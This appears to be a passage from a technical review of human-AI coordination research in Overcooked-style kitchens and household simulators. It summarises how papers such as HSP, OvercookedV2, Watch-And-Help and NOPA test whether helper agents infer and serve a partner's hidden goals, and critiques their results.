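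The test was also somewhat easy, because the saved states came from games between the same ten agents that later met in cross-play. Each agent had therefore practised situations that its future partners tended to create. An agent from outside the group might have caused more trouble, and a person could too. Gessler and colleagues tried the agents in Carroll and colleagues' online demo. Even in Cramped Room, a kitchen where the gap between self-play and cross-play was only 2 points, the agents stopped making progress if a human player left plates on several counters. Some stood in a corner, and others kept picking up an onion and putting it down again.

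Unfamiliar states also can't explain why the joint planner did badly with the proxy, because the planner could plan from any state. But it was wrong about how its partner would move. Both explanations can be right. Trained agents may fail mainly because they don't know what to do in a new situation, and planners because they predict their partner badly.

Gessler and colleagues later built a version of the game in which some cooks can't see the recipe, but researchers still use the original. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varies both the partners and the environments in training, and tests the resulting agents in cross-play, with a human proxy and with real people. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), agents generally scored lower with people than with other agents, which the paper attributes to the players' differing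 experience of the game. It also counts collisions per delivery, since the score alone gives little information about how the two cooks worked together.

### Who used whose onion

A pair can score well with very little cooperation. If one cook makes soup while the other stands in a corner, both get the points. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes counting how often one cook uses what the other has done.

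They describe each action by the facts that must be true before it and the facts that it makes true. Suppose that one cook puts an onion on the counter in Counter Circuit. This makes it true that there is an onion on the counter. If the other cook later picks the onion up, that action required the same fact. The two actions form an interdependence, which in general is a pair of actions by different players $i$ and $j$ for which

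$$\text{add}(a_j^{t_0}) \subseteq \text{pre}(a_i^{t_0+k})$$

Here $\text{add}$ is what the first action makes true, $\text{pre}$ is what the second action requires, and $k$ is the number of steps between them. To be constructive, the interdependence must also involve an onion that ends up in a soup that counts towards the goal and isn't just passed back and forth, meaning that the first cook doesn't get it back and the second hadn't already held it. Without these conditions, two cooks could get a high count by repeatedly passing one onion between them.

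Biswas and colleagues tested four agents, each named after its training method (FCP, MEP, HSP and COLE). Each method creates a varied population of partners, then trains an agent to play with them. The tests used two layouts, Forced Coordination, where the cooks have to cooperate, and Counter Circuit, where cooperation is optional.

One test in Counter Circuit used a scripted partner that put onions on the counter for the agent to pick up, cook and serve. FCP, HSP, COLE and MEP had all trained with many partners so that they could work with strangers, but they did badly. FCP and HSP ignored every onion and scored nothing, while COLE ignored 89% and MEP 76%. COLE averaged 0.6 constructive interdependencies per game, compared with about 4.4 if both partners had followed the plan.

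When each agent played with a copy of itself in the same kitchen, COLE and HSP both scored 120. COLE's games averaged 10.2 constructive interdependencies, while HSP's averaged 1.8. The scores alone don't reflect this difference in how well the pairs worked together.

In the main study, 31 students played with the agents. In Counter Circuit, the agents failed to use 70% to 98% of the objects that people made available to them, compared with 37% to 41% in Forced Coordination. Some of those objects may not have been offers, because the measure counts any onion that someone puts down, for whatever reason, as an attempt to cooperate. The correlation between score and constructive interdependence was 0.81 in Forced Coordination and 0.19 in Counter Circuit.

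The high correlation in Forced Coordination is partly due to the kitchen's layout, which requires three onions and a dish to cross the counter for every soup. A pair that serves more soups will therefore almost inevitably have more constructive interdependencies. FCP playing with itself, for example, averaged 80 points, or four soups, and 16 constructive interdependencies, exactly four per soup. The low correlation in Counter Circuit is more informative because the cooks there can choose whether to cooperate.

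The researchers also added a bonus for constructive interdependence to the training reward of FCP, MEP and HSP. The agents learned to use each other's work more, but their scores stayed about the same. This is promising for training more cooperative agents, and it confirms that the ordinary score depends little on cooperation in this kind of task.

Constructive interdependence doesn't measure goal inference. An agent that picks up every onion its partner leaves on the counter is a better teammate than one that ignores them, but it can do this without inferring its partner's goal, because onions in the game are only used to make soup.

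### A helper that is not told about soup

A helper can be kept ignorant of the goal even in Overcooked-AI, if the researchers leave the soup reward out of its training. The empowerment helper from *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* worked this way. Its partner was an imitation model of a person. The helper learned to estimate how much more likely a future state $s^+$ becomes once we know the person's current action:

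$$\log \frac{P(s^+ \mid s, a^H)}{P(s^+ \mid s)}$$

Its own reward was based on this quantity, so it learned to bring about situations in which the person's choices make a difference.

It scored higher than a helper that acted at random and, more surprisingly, higher than one that tried to infer the person's reward from her behaviour. In Cramped Room, the reward-inferring helper scored 39, well below the random one. In Coordination Ring, all the helpers scored between 5.7 and 8.4, less than half the value of a single soup.

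The person always wanted soup, so too many possible goals can't explain why the reward-inferring helper failed. It failed at the harder technical task of reconstructing a numerical reward from someone's play, which doesn't show that helpers do better without goal inference. The comparison also had no oracle helper, so we can't tell how much the empowerment helper lost by not knowing about soup. An oracle would have been easy to add by training an agent on the soup reward with the same partner.

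One episode in Coordination Ring suggests that it did lose something. The helper waited for the person to put an onion into an empty pot, then added another, even though a second pot was already nearly full. A helper aiming to make soup would have had good reason to finish that one first.

### Working out what the partner is about to do

Even in a kitchen with a known recipe, helping a partner depends on inferring what she intends to do. A cook who knows that the order is for salad still has to notice whether her partner is about to chop the tomato, because otherwise both may reach for it.

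In *Too many cooks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues built a method called Bayesian Delegation around this idea. They used their own kitchens, also inspired by *Overcooked*, with three recipes: a chopped tomato, a tomato and lettuce dish, and a salad. Every cook knows the recipe and its subtasks, such as bringing the tomato to the knife or the chopped lettuce to the plate, but the cooks can't talk to each other.

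Each agent keeps a probability for every possible division of the work. With two cooks and two subtasks, there are four divisions, two in which the cooks take different subtasks and two in which they share one. At the start, the agent gives more weight to subtasks that can be finished quickly and rules out those that can't begin yet. It then updates these probabilities as it watches everyone act:

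$$P(d \mid H) \propto P(d) \prod_t P(a_t \mid s_t, d)$$

Here $d$ is a division of the work and $H$ is the history so far. This is the same rule as for beliefs about a hidden goal, with $d$ in place of $\theta$. An action is evidence for a division if it would bring the cook closer to finishing the subtask that the division assigns them. For example, if the partner walks towards the tomato, the agent gives more weight to the divisions in which she chops it. The agent then picks the most likely division and plans its next move.

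Wang and colleagues compared this with four simpler agents, each of which leaves something out. The table gives the average number of steps to finish a recipe over nine combinations of kitchen and recipe, with a limit of 100 steps.

| Agent | What it leaves out | Two of a kind | Three of a kind | With other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | nothing | 35.3 | 34.5 | 48.3 |
| Fixed beliefs | updating on what others do | 37.6 | 41.3 | 50.0 |
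| Uniform priors | the initial preference for quick subtasks | 50.4 | 56.8 | 48.8 |
| Divide and conquer | sharing a subtask | 71.6 | 67.2 | 62.5 |
| Greedy | any thought of what others are doing | 71.1 | 75.9 | 63.4 |

The greedy agent does badly, so considering what the other cooks might be working on clearly helps. The fixed-beliefs agent is a more useful comparison because it treats subtasks the way a goal-blind helper treats goals. It takes into account which divisions of work are likely but ignores the evidence from its partner's actions. When two agents of the same kind worked together, fixed-beliefs agents needed only about two more steps than Bayesian Delegation agents, and the difference was about as small when each was paired with other kinds of agent. Apparently, a cook can infer most of what it needs to know from the recipe and the state of the kitchen.

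Watching the partner matters more when the work is harder to divide. With three cooks, the fixed-beliefs agents needed nearly seven more steps. They also had trouble making salad in a kitchen divided by a counter, where neither cook can do everything and the ingredients can be combined in three different orders. Two of these agents often each held an item that had to be combined with the other's, and neither would put theirs down. Agents using Bayesian Delegation could break the deadlock by yielding.

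Bayesian Delegation's inferences also resemble people's. Wang and colleagues showed 45 people six scenes of two agents cooking and asked them at various points what each agent was working on. Bayesian Delegation's probabilities correlated with people's answers at 0.78, compared with 0.69 for the fixed-beliefs model and 0.17 for the greedy model.

A kitchen with a known recipe can test whether an agent infers intentions, at least at the level of subtasks. Inferring a goal is different in two ways. First, a wrong guess about a subtask wastes some time, but a wrong guess about the goal can produce the wrong meal. If both cooks chop vegetables for a salad that both know they are making, they still end up with a salad. Second, the partner can adapt to a wrong guess about a subtask. If the helper takes the tomato she was going to chop, she can chop the lettuce and be just as happy with the outcome.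 But if she wanted salad and the helper cooks soup, she can't fix the mistake by changing what she wanted.

Bayesian Delegation could be extended to assign probabilities to recipes as well as to divisions of work. To test whether that helps, an experimenter would have to give the recipe to only one of the cooks.

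## Kitchen games with hidden recipes or preferences

Several newer kitchen games give one cook information that the other lacks. This may be the recipe, the partner's tastes, the customers' wishes or the dishes the partner can make. Few of these games test goal inference, which requires that the hidden information be what the partner wants and that the score depend on whether the partner gets it.

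### A recipe that only one cook can see

Gessler and colleagues built OvercookedV2 because they found the original kitchens unsuitable for testing how agents play with strangers. A soup still takes three ingredients, but there can be several recipes. At the start of each episode, the game picks a recipe at random and displays it on a block called the recipe indicator. Cooks can read the indicator only from nearby. In the experiments, the cooks saw no further than two cells and started from random positions.

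The game had two recipes, each using three units of a single ingredient. A correct soup earned 20 points and a wrong one lost 20. The game drew a new recipe after each correct delivery.

The penalty is meant to stop a cook who can't see the recipe from ignoring their partner, making the two soups in turn, and still collecting plenty of points. Gessler and colleagues say that it reduces this strategy's expected return to zero, which is correct if the recipe stays the same throughout the episode. But if the recipe changes only after a correct delivery, the soup that follows a wrong one is always right. About two thirds of the soups would then be correct, and a cook who made eight would average about 50 points. So 50 is a fairer baseline than zero in kitchens where one cook can do everything.

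The new layouts come in three families, each with a simpler and a harder version. They differ in how the cook who can't see the recipe might find it out:

| Family | Ways to find out the recipe |
|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination | a button displays the recipe for a while, but pressing it costs points |
| Test-Time Protocol Formation | no button, but the cooks learn when a delivery was correct, so they can work out a code by trial and error |
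| Demo Cook | no button or feedback, but the cook who knows the recipe can start making it |

Gessler and colleagues compared four ways of training agents. Two were ordinary self-play and self-play from varied starting states, as in their earlier experiment. In the third, other-play, two copies of an agent train together, but each may see the two ingredients swapped, which makes it harder to settle on a code tied to one of them. The fourth, fictitious co-play (FCP), trains an agent with eight self-play agents, each saved at three stages of its own training. In the table, the first number is the average score with the agent's usual partner and the second is the cross-play score. (The 180 is an estimate from the reported gap.)

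| Layout | Self-play | Varied starts | Other-play | FCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination Simple | 154 / −55 | 156 / −17 | 122 / 4 | 64 / 46 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | 164 / −12 | 165 / −16 | 121 / −9 | 86 / 6 |
| Test-Time Simple | 145 / −81 | 161 / −55 | 121 / −3 | 35 / 6 |
| Test-Time Wide | 194 / −30 | 137 / −12 | 175 / −11 | 95 / 23 |
| Demo Cook Simple | 172 / 36 | 170 / 112 | 149 / 47 | 22 / 1 |
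| Demo Cook Wide | about 180 / 40 | 192 / 60 | 162 / 62 | 45 / 13 |

Self-play agents developed private codes, such as putting a certain ingredient on the middle counter. A new partner didn't know the code, so the pair either stopped working or kept delivering the wrong soup. The −81 in Test-Time Simple means they delivered about four more wrong soups than right ones. In the first two families, no method reached 50 points with new partners, so a cook who alternated between the soups might have done better.

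Demo Cook comes closest to testing whether a helper can infer a goal from actions. In Grounded Coordination, the cook who sees the recipe can't make the soup. It can only press the button, which leaves nothing to infer, or send a signal whose meaning the other cook must already know. In Demo Cook, the cook who sees the recipe can put the first ingredient into the pot. This is a useful step towards the soup and evidence of which soup it is, and a cook who had never met the helper would have good reason to do the same. The recipe also meets both conditions from the start of this section, because it is a goal that only one cook knows and both cooks lose points if they get it wrong.

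The inference is easy, though, because with two recipes a single ingredient is enough to identify the right one. The rest of the task is ordinary coordination. Unfamiliar situations also explain part of the failure, since varying the starting states raised the cross-play score in Demo Cook Simple from 36 to 112. This helped much less in Demo Cook Wide. All the partners were trained agents, and Gessler and colleagues left tests with people to future work.

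*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) uses Demo Cook Simple to test a method inspired by how people follow each other's gaze. Each agent receives a map of the parts of the scene that its partner's network weighted most heavily one step earlier, and is also trained to attend to the objects its partner will attend to next. This method had the highest cross-play score of the methods compared. But the map gives agents evidence about their partner's intentions that the original task doesn't provide, and a helper working with a person would need something like eye tracking to get it.

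In *Collab-Overcooked* (2025), the cooks are language models that can talk to each other. Only the chef has the recipe, and only the assistant can take ingredients from the dispensers, so the chef has to ask for what the dish needs. The score depends on the recipe, but the assistant can follow the chef's instructions and has little need to work out the goal from the chef's behaviour. The game therefore tests how well one model gives directions and the other follows them.

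### A partner who prefers tomatoes

People don't always play for points. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a kitchen called Distant Tomato, where cooks can make soup from three onions or three tomatoes. Either soup is worth 20 points, but a mixture is worth nothing. The tomatoes are further away, so onion soup is the faster way to score.

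When Yu and colleagues trained a population of partners with FCP, they all learned to cook only onion soup. A helper trained with this population had never worked with a partner who wanted tomatoes. If a person put tomatoes in a pot, the helper added onions and ruined the soup.

Their solution, Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP), is to train the helper with partners who have unusual tastes. The game has two reward functions. One gives the usual points, and the other is a hidden reward that only the partner sees:

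$$R_w(s, a_1, a_2) = w^\top \phi(s, a_1, a_2)$$

Here $\phi$ records which events the two cooks' actions $a_1$ and $a_2$ cause in state $s$, such as picking up an onion or delivering a soup. The weights $w$ specify how much the partner likes or dislikes each event. In the onion-only kitchens, for instance, putting an onion into a pot can be worth −10, 0 or 10 to the partner.

Training has two stages:

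1. **Making the partners.** The researchers draw weights at random and train a pair of agents for each draw. One agent maximises the hidden reward and the other maximises points. From 36 partners made in this way, the researchers keep 18 that behave as differently as possible, judged by how often each event happens. They add 18 partners that trained for points.
2. **Training the helper.** The helper plays with partners picked at random from this pool and learns to maximise points. It isn't told the weights, but it can remember what its partner has done.

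Yu and colleagues prove that, for any fixed way of playing, there is a hidden reward under which a partner would play that way. This makes hidden rewards a flexible way to generate partners, but a hidden reward need not represent a partner's preferences. For example, some hidden reward fits a cook who puts dishes on the counter out of habit, even if she would rather not have them there. The proof doesn't cover people who change how they play in response to the helper.

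The researchers tested HSP with scripted partners that weren't in the training pool. They compared it with FCP and two similar methods, MEP and TrajDiv, whose training partners all play for points. These are some of the average scores:

| Kitchen | What the scripted partner does | FCP | MEP | TrajDiv | HSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant Tomato | puts tomatoes into pots | 16 | 20 | 23 | 278 |
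| Distant Tomato | puts in tomatoes half the time, delivers soup half the time | 178 | 180 | 165 | 235 |
| Many Orders | puts tomatoes into pots | 283 | 226 | 259 | 318 |
| Counter Circuit | puts onions on counters | 64 | 89 | 82 | 108 |
| Coordination Ring | puts onions on counters | 109 | 124 | 117 | 121 |

The difference in the first row is very large, but it doesn't show that the helper had worked out its partner's tastes. Both cooks can see what is in the pots, so a helper could do well by adding whatever ingredient is already there, without remembering who put it there or working out why.

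Training in Distant Tomato also rewarded this behaviour directly. A helper earned 10 bonus points for picking up a tomato when a pot contained only tomatoes and its partner wasn't holding one. It earned another 5 for putting a tomato into a suitable pot, but lost 15 for starting a tomato soup itself. The same bonuses applied to all four methods, but helpers whose partners cooked only onions had little chance to earn them. So the varied partners mattered, as Yu and colleagues argue, but the helper didn't learn to finish tomato soups from the game's score alone.

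Sixty volunteers then played with the helpers, 12 in each of five kitchens. The researchers made the helpers wait seven steps before each move because people in earlier trials had disliked partners much faster than themselves. At first, the volunteers could play however they liked, and they ranked the four helpers by how much each one assisted. They clearly preferred HSP in every kitchen except Coordination Ring, where they ranked MEP higher.

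Next, each volunteer played 24 games for the highest possible score. In Counter Circuit, HSP averaged more than 155 points, compared with about 134 for the next best helper, a difference of one soup. In Many Orders, it averaged 383 and the others between 317 and 324, largely because it used a middle pot that they tended to ignore. In Distant Tomato, it correctly added an average of 1.41 ingredients per game to pots that already had tomatoes, while the other helpers never did. When the volunteers preferred onions, HSP scored about as well as the others.

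HSP's helper is rewarded for points, not for its partner's hidden reward. It helps with tomato soup because a ruined soup is worth nothing. If it could score more by filling the other pots with onions, it would have no reason to avoid doing so for a partner who dislikes onion soup. The helper adapts to its partner's preference as it would to a slow walking pace, but satisfying that preference isn't its goal. This isn't an assistance game, because the two players have different rewards.

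The same kitchen could test whether an agent helps its partner if the agent were scored on the partner's hidden reward, which the researchers already had for every partner they generated. Real people's rewards aren't known, so the closest substitute is the ranking after free play. Yu and colleagues consider human feedback their most fundamental measure because someone with unusual tastes may not be trying to score points.

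### Waiters, chefs and three salads

Chang, Jensen and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous Training of Mixed-Role Human Actors in a Partially-Observable Environment*, added a waiter to Overcooked-AI. The waiter sees which dishes the next four customers like and how much they might tip, then recommends a dish for each customer and an order in which to serve them. The chef sees these recommendations but not the preferences behind them. Potatoes are scarce and particularly useful, and only the chef knows how many are left. The chef first gets a short turn to prepare. The waiter and chef then take turns three times, and the team earns the customers' tips.

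The score rewards serving the customers' hidden preferences, but the waiter passes on most of that information through recommendations. The chef has to infer a preference mainly when a recommendation is impossible to follow. If there are no potatoes left, for example, the chef has to choose another dish without knowing what the customer would accept, though the waiter's earlier recommendations might offer a clue. The total in tips doesn't distinguish a chef who is good at this from one who just cooks quickly. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't separate one player's contribution from the other's.

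The game was designed to test whether people can practise teamwork with an AI partner. Of the 52 volunteers, some of those who played the waiter practised for 75 minutes with a human chef, an AI chef that imitated people's choices, or a programmed chef that followed recommendations, while others had no practice. During practice, teams with human chefs earned the most, followed by those with the programmed chef. But when all the waiters later played with human chefs, tips did not differ significantly between the groups, including the one that hadn't practised. The study was small and used random sets of customers, so it could easily have missed a real benefit.

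*NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) uses a kitchen with three recipes: potato and broccoli salad, lettuce and onion salad, and tomato and carrot salad. Each cook has to contribute one of the two ingredients. Any of the salads counts as a success, but the cooks have to settle on the same one without talking.

Biswas and colleagues first trained partners to adapt to simple agents that always make a particular salad, then trained the helper with these adaptive partners. With new partners of the same kind, the helper succeeded in 82% of episodes, compared with 63% when the same design trained only with the simple agents. Five other designs also did better with this nested training.

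The helper often succeeded by choosing first. It committed to a salad before its partner in about 80% of episodes, and when it did, the partner went along with its choice 84% of the time. This is sensible when any salad will do, but if the partner wanted a particular salad, it could steer her away from it. The game can therefore reward behaviour that would make a helper worse at serving a hidden goal.

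In another version, each partner can make only some of the salads, and the helper doesn't know which. The helper learned to pick up an ingredient and wait for a reaction. If the partner could use that ingredient, she fetched the matching one after a median of 12 steps, compared with 29 if she couldn't. When the ingredient was wrong for her, the helper switched to a suitable one 61% of the time, though even then only 21% of those episodes succeeded. Overall, the helper succeeded in 77% of episodes, compared with 41% for the best of the other methods, which didn't have nested training.

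The helper here acts to get information, as an optimal player of an assistance game would, but it is finding out what its partner can do, not what she wants.

In a trial with 25 people, who could make every salad, pairs succeeded in 80% of episodes with the nested helper and 52% with PACE, the method chosen as its strongest competitor. People also rated the nested helper as more adaptive. Its results improved over the five episodes of a round, while PACE's stayed flat. Biswas and colleagues list hidden goals, where the helper doesn't know which outcome the person prefers, as future work.

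### A hidden goal behind locked doors

*Proactive Assistance Agent with Online Goal Recognition* (Shen, Hu and Zhang, 2026) uses locked rooms instead of a kitchen, but its experiment includes a comparison that the kitchen studies lack. A simulated person is trying to reach one of two to six possible destinations. The helper doesn't know which one, but it can fetch keys and unlock doors for her. Its score is the number of steps it saves her.

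The helper keeps a probability for each destination, updates it as she moves, and chooses the job with the highest expected saving. Shen and colleagues compare it with a properly goal-blind helper, which chooses jobs in the same way but always treats every destination as equally likely.

She needed 40.0 steps on average by herself. The goal-blind helper saved her 10.1 steps and the full helper saved 13.7, so most of the full helper's benefit didn't depend on watching her. A third helper, which chose the most likely destination after observing six actions and never reconsidered, saved 9.9 steps, slightly fewer than the goal-blind helper. There was no oracle helper that knew her goal from the start, so we can't calculate how much of the possible benefit from knowing it the full helper achieved.

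Watching her saved about one more step when there were two possible destinations, and nearly five more when there were five.

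## Watch-And-Help and its online version

The simulated person in Shen and colleagues' locked rooms had at most six possible destinations. At home, a person might want any of hundreds of combinations of objects, and a helper that puts them in the wrong place can undo her work. *Watch-And-Help* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2021) tests helpers in this setting in two stages. The helper first watches a person do a household task, then helps her do the same task in a different apartment. A later version, Online Watch-And-Help, has no demonstration, so the helper must work out the goal while the person is already working toward it.

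### The apartments and the person in them

Both versions use VirtualHome-Social, which Puig and colleagues made by extending an earlier simulator, VirtualHome, so that several characters can act at once. It has seven apartments. In one step, a character can walk a metre towards something, open or close a container, or pick up or put down an object. Characters can only handle objects they can see, but they still have an average of 167 possible actions per step. The simulator can supply camera images, but the helpers in these experiments received symbolic descriptions listing the objects and the relations between them, such as an apple being in the fridge.

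A goal is a set of goal predicates with a count for each. For example, a person might want two plates and one wine glass on the dinner table, and any two plates will do. Each goal has 2 to 8 predicates, drawn from 30 types that belong to five activities:

| Activity | Predicate types | What the person wants |
|---|---|---|
| Set the table | 4 | plates, forks, water glasses and wine glasses on the dinner table |
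| Put away groceries | 7 | cupcakes, pancakes, pound cakes, puddings, apples, juice and wine in the fridge |
| Prepare a meal | 8 | the same seven things and a coffee pot on the dinner table |
| Wash dishes | 4 | plates, forks and both kinds of glass in the dishwasher |
| Read a book | 7 | to sit on the sofa with a book, and have snacks or drinks on the coffee table |

The activities involve many of the same objects but require putting them in different places. A helper that has the wrong goal may therefore undo the person's work, for example by taking food out of the fridge just after the person has put it there.

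The simulated partner is a planning program. It has a list of the objects in the apartment but not their locations, and it sees only the room it is in, without the insides of closed containers. At first, it treats every location as equally likely. At each step, it updates these probabilities, picks one arrangement of the apartment that fits them, and plans for it. It orders its subgoals using Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out many sequences of choices in simulation. It then works backwards from the next subgoal to an action it can take now, takes it, and plans again, so it can react to whatever the helper has changed.

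Puig and colleagues chose a planner because they didn't expect programs that imitate people, like the ones Carroll and colleagues used in Overcooked-AI, to reliably complete such long tasks while seeing only part of the apartment.

### Watching first, helping later

In the Watch stage, the helper gets a complete recording of the partner achieving her goal alone. In the Help stage, both start in another apartment, where the partner has the same goal but the objects are in different places. The episode succeeds once every predicate in her goal is true, and fails if that hasn't happened after 250 steps.

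Watch-And-Help has 1,011 training tasks, in which the helper learns the true goal, and another 5,303 demonstrations for training goal inference alone. The two test sets have 100 tasks each, with combinations of predicates that never occur in training and two apartments where the helper has never worked. Each goal in the first test set comes from a single activity, while each goal in the second mixes two, such as putting away groceries and washing dishes.

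A neural network infers the goal from the recording by predicting a count for each of the 30 predicate types. The table gives its results on the first test set. Precision is the share of the predicted predicates that were in the goal, and recall is the share of the goal's predicates that the network found.

| What the network receives | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Every state in the recording | 0.85 | 0.96 |
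| The last observation only | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| The partner's actions | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Nothing (chance) | 0.08 | 0.09 |

The goals are too varied to guess, but they are easy to infer from a full demonstration. A list of everything the partner picked up and where she put it is nearly the same as her goal, so the almost perfect score in the third row isn't surprising. Even the last observation alone reveals most of her goal.

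Using the goal is harder. Puig and colleagues built helpers from two parts, one to pick the next subgoal and one to find the actions that achieve it. Their main helper used planning for both parts, like the simulated partner. A hybrid helper used reinforcement learning to pick subgoals and planning to carry them out. Both helped effectively when given inferred goals. A third helper, which used reinforcement learning for both parts, did no better than one that acted at random. It often picked up the right object but failed to put it in the right place, so a low score in the Help stage may not be due to poor goal inference.

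The planner did better when it knew the true goal, but it then also had access to the partner's plan and left her next subgoal to her, so this comparison overstates the value of knowing the goal. Two oracles had a different extra advantage, a view of the whole apartment, so none of the comparisons changes only the helper's knowledge of the goal.

A planner that pursued a random goal made things worse. It came into conflict with the partner in 40% of episodes, and in 65% of those involving groceries or meals, often undoing what she had done. Conflict was probably more common with food because all seven groceries can also be part of a meal.

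Random actions sometimes helped. When the helper happened to open a cupboard, the partner could see what was inside and find what she needed sooner. On average, though, she did not do significantly better with the random helper than alone. A helper that opened containers on purpose could be useful without knowing anything about her goal, so it would have been a good goal-blind comparison, but Puig and colleagues didn't include one.

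### Faster on average, but more failures

On the second test set, the goal inference network's precision fell to 0.68 and its recall to 0.64. Puig and colleagues think it had overfit to the combinations in its training data. The partner completed 95.4% of these tasks alone but only 88.6% with the planner-based helper, even though the helper's average speedup of 0.21 looks like a success.

These results are compatible because speedup is a ratio that weights gains more heavily than losses. Suppose the partner working alone takes 100 steps on each of two tasks. With a helper, one takes 50 steps and the other 200. The speedups are 1 and −0.5, so the average is 0.25, even though the two tasks together now take 250 steps instead of 200.

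Puig and colleagues also defined a reward that combines success and speed. It gives 1 for achieving the goal and subtracts 0.004 for every step, so a failure after 250 steps scores −1. Losing 6.8 successes in every 100 tasks lowers the average reward by 0.068, as much as 17 extra steps per task would. The helper would therefore have to save more than 17 steps per task on average, counting the failures, to be better than no helper. They don't report this reward for the mixed tasks, so it is unclear whether the helper was a net benefit.

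The simulated partner may cause some of the failures. If the helper keeps moving an object the partner needs, she keeps moving it back until time runs out, whereas real people tended to notice the conflict and finish something else first.

### What a demonstration leaves out

In Watch-And-Help, all the watching happens before the timed helping stage begins, so the helper never has to choose between acting early and watching longer, the choice that made the table-setting example difficult. It also has no reason to start with the parts of the task that are certain.

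The test also doesn't require the helper to revise its guess about the partner's goal. If the partner takes a plate back off the table, that is good evidence that the guess is wrong. But the helpers in the study settled on a goal before the Help stage and kept to it. Puig and colleagues concluded from the conflicts that a helper should adjust its guess by watching what the partner does in the new apartment.

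One advantage of the separation is that a helper can't just copy the partner's movements, because the two apartments differ. The helper has to recognise that she wanted two plates on the table, wherever the plates are. But people rarely demonstrate an entire task just before they need help with it.

### Online Watch-And-Help

Four of the same researchers removed the demonstration in *NOPA*. The helper now meets the partner at the start of her task and has to infer the goal from what she does. The goals come from five types of task:

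| Task | What can vary | Number of goals |
|---|---|---|
| Set the table | one to three sets of a plate, a fork and a glass; water or wine glasses; kitchen or coffee table | 12 |
| Load the dishwasher | three to seven items, in any mix of forks, plates, water glasses and wine glasses | 315 |
| Stock the fridge | three to seven items, in any mix of salmon, apples, cupcakes and puddings | 315 |
| Prepare a meal | one to three portions of salmon, apple and a dessert; cupcake or pudding; kitchen table, coffee table or stove | 18 |
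| Get snacks | nothing | 1 |

The two large numbers come from counting mixtures. There are $\binom{n+3}{3}$ ways to choose $n$ items from four types when the order doesn't matter, which gives $20 + 35 + 56 + 84 + 120 = 315$ for three to seven items. There are 661 goals in total.

The helper may be uncertain about which objects the partner wants, how many, and where they should go. Setting the table and preparing a meal involve all three kinds of uncertainty. Loading the dishwasher and stocking the fridge each have only one possible destination, so the helper knows where to put things as soon as it recognises the task.

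The number of goals is a poor guide to how hard it is to help. Of the 315 dishwasher goals, 205 include at least one fork, so a helper that puts a fork in the dishwasher is fairly likely to be right. Setting the table has only 12 goals, but half use the kitchen table and half use the coffee table. A helper that picks a table too early can carry everything to the wrong place.

The researchers recorded 6,000 training episodes of the partner working alone in five apartments. They tested the helpers on 100 episodes in the other two apartments, again with a limit of 250 steps.

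### How NOPA decides what to fetch

The researchers' method, Neurally-guided Online Probabilistic Assistance (NOPA), repeatedly proposes possible goals, rejects those that don't fit the partner's behaviour, and looks for a subgoal worth helping with.

**Proposing goals.** A neural network compares the current state of the apartment with the initial one and produces a probability distribution over goals, from which the method draws 20 proposals. The network's input leaves out the order of events, because the network was trained on a partner working alone and the order may be quite different with a helper present. As a result, the input also doesn't show who moved an object. If the helper puts a plate on the table, the network gets the same input as if the partner had put it there, although only the partner's action would be evidence about her goal.

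**Rejecting goals.** The second step checks each proposal against the partner's actions. A planner predicts what she would do over the next 15 steps if she had the proposed goal. If she then does something that isn't in the predicted plan, the method discards the proposal. This is called inverse planning because it uses plans to work backwards from actions to goals. When no proposals are left, or the 15 steps are over, the network generates another 20.

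In one episode, the partner walks towards the dishwasher at step 2, and the method rejects goals involving the apples and salmon nearby. She takes a fork at step 8, which makes it very likely that she is setting a table for at least one person. When she walks to the kitchen table at step 10, it becomes clear which table she is setting. The helper infers only later that she is setting it for three.

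This is a rough version of Bayes' rule, in which an action either fits a proposal or rules it out. It can discard the right goal if the partner pursues it in an unexpected way, though several proposals can share a goal and have different plans. The method also has an advantage in the simulated tests, because it predicts the partner with the same built-in planner that controls her. A person is less predictable, but in a small trial, NOPA's speedup did not differ significantly when people played the partner.

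**Choosing a subgoal.** The remaining proposals give each possible subgoal $e$ a probability $p(e)$, the share of them that include it. The helper estimates how many steps the partner and the helper would each need to achieve it, and calculates its value:

$$V(e) = w_r\, p(e) \max(L_{\text{partner}} - L_{\text{helper}}, 0) - w_c L_{\text{helper}} - w_m \Delta(e)$$

The first term is the expected number of steps saved, and the second penalizes the helper's own effort. In the third, $\Delta(e)$ measures how much further the apartment would be from its initial state. This restoring term discourages the helper from moving things unnecessarily and rewards it for putting back objects that turn out not to be needed. The three $w$s are weights, and the researchers set the first two to 1.

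Suppose that the partner needs 30 steps to put a plate on the table and the helper needs 12. If we leave out the restoring term, the value is

$$V = p(30 - 12) - 12 = 18p - 12$$

Doing nothing has a value of zero, so helping is better only if $p$ is greater than 12/18, or two thirds. In general, $p$ must be greater than $L_{\text{helper}} / (L_{\text{partner}} - L_{\text{helper}})$. Even when the helper is certain of the subgoal, helping is better only if the partner would take more than twice as long as the helper.

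The 30 steps are only for illustration, because the method's predictions stop after 15. If a subgoal is part of a proposed goal but doesn't appear in any predicted plan, the method counts it as taking the partner 100 steps. A 12-step errand for such a subgoal needs a probability of only 12/88, or about 14%, so three of the 20 proposals would be enough. A 40-step errand would need 40/60, which is again two thirds. By contrast, if the partner might achieve the subgoal within 15 steps, the helper's errand can take at most seven. Under this rule, the helper tends to leave the partner's next job to her and start on later ones, which keeps them out of each other's way without any agreement about who does what.

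The subgoals also include intermediate steps, such as the partner holding a plate. If half of the proposals put the plate on the kitchen table and half put it on the coffee table, each location has a probability of one half. But the partner has to pick up the plate in both cases, so the helper can bring it to her and let her decide where it goes.

### How well the helpers did

The oracle achieved a speedup of 1.29, meaning the task took about 44% of the steps the partner needs alone. *NOPA* gives most of the other speedups only in a bar chart, but its method did better than every other helper that was not given the true goal.

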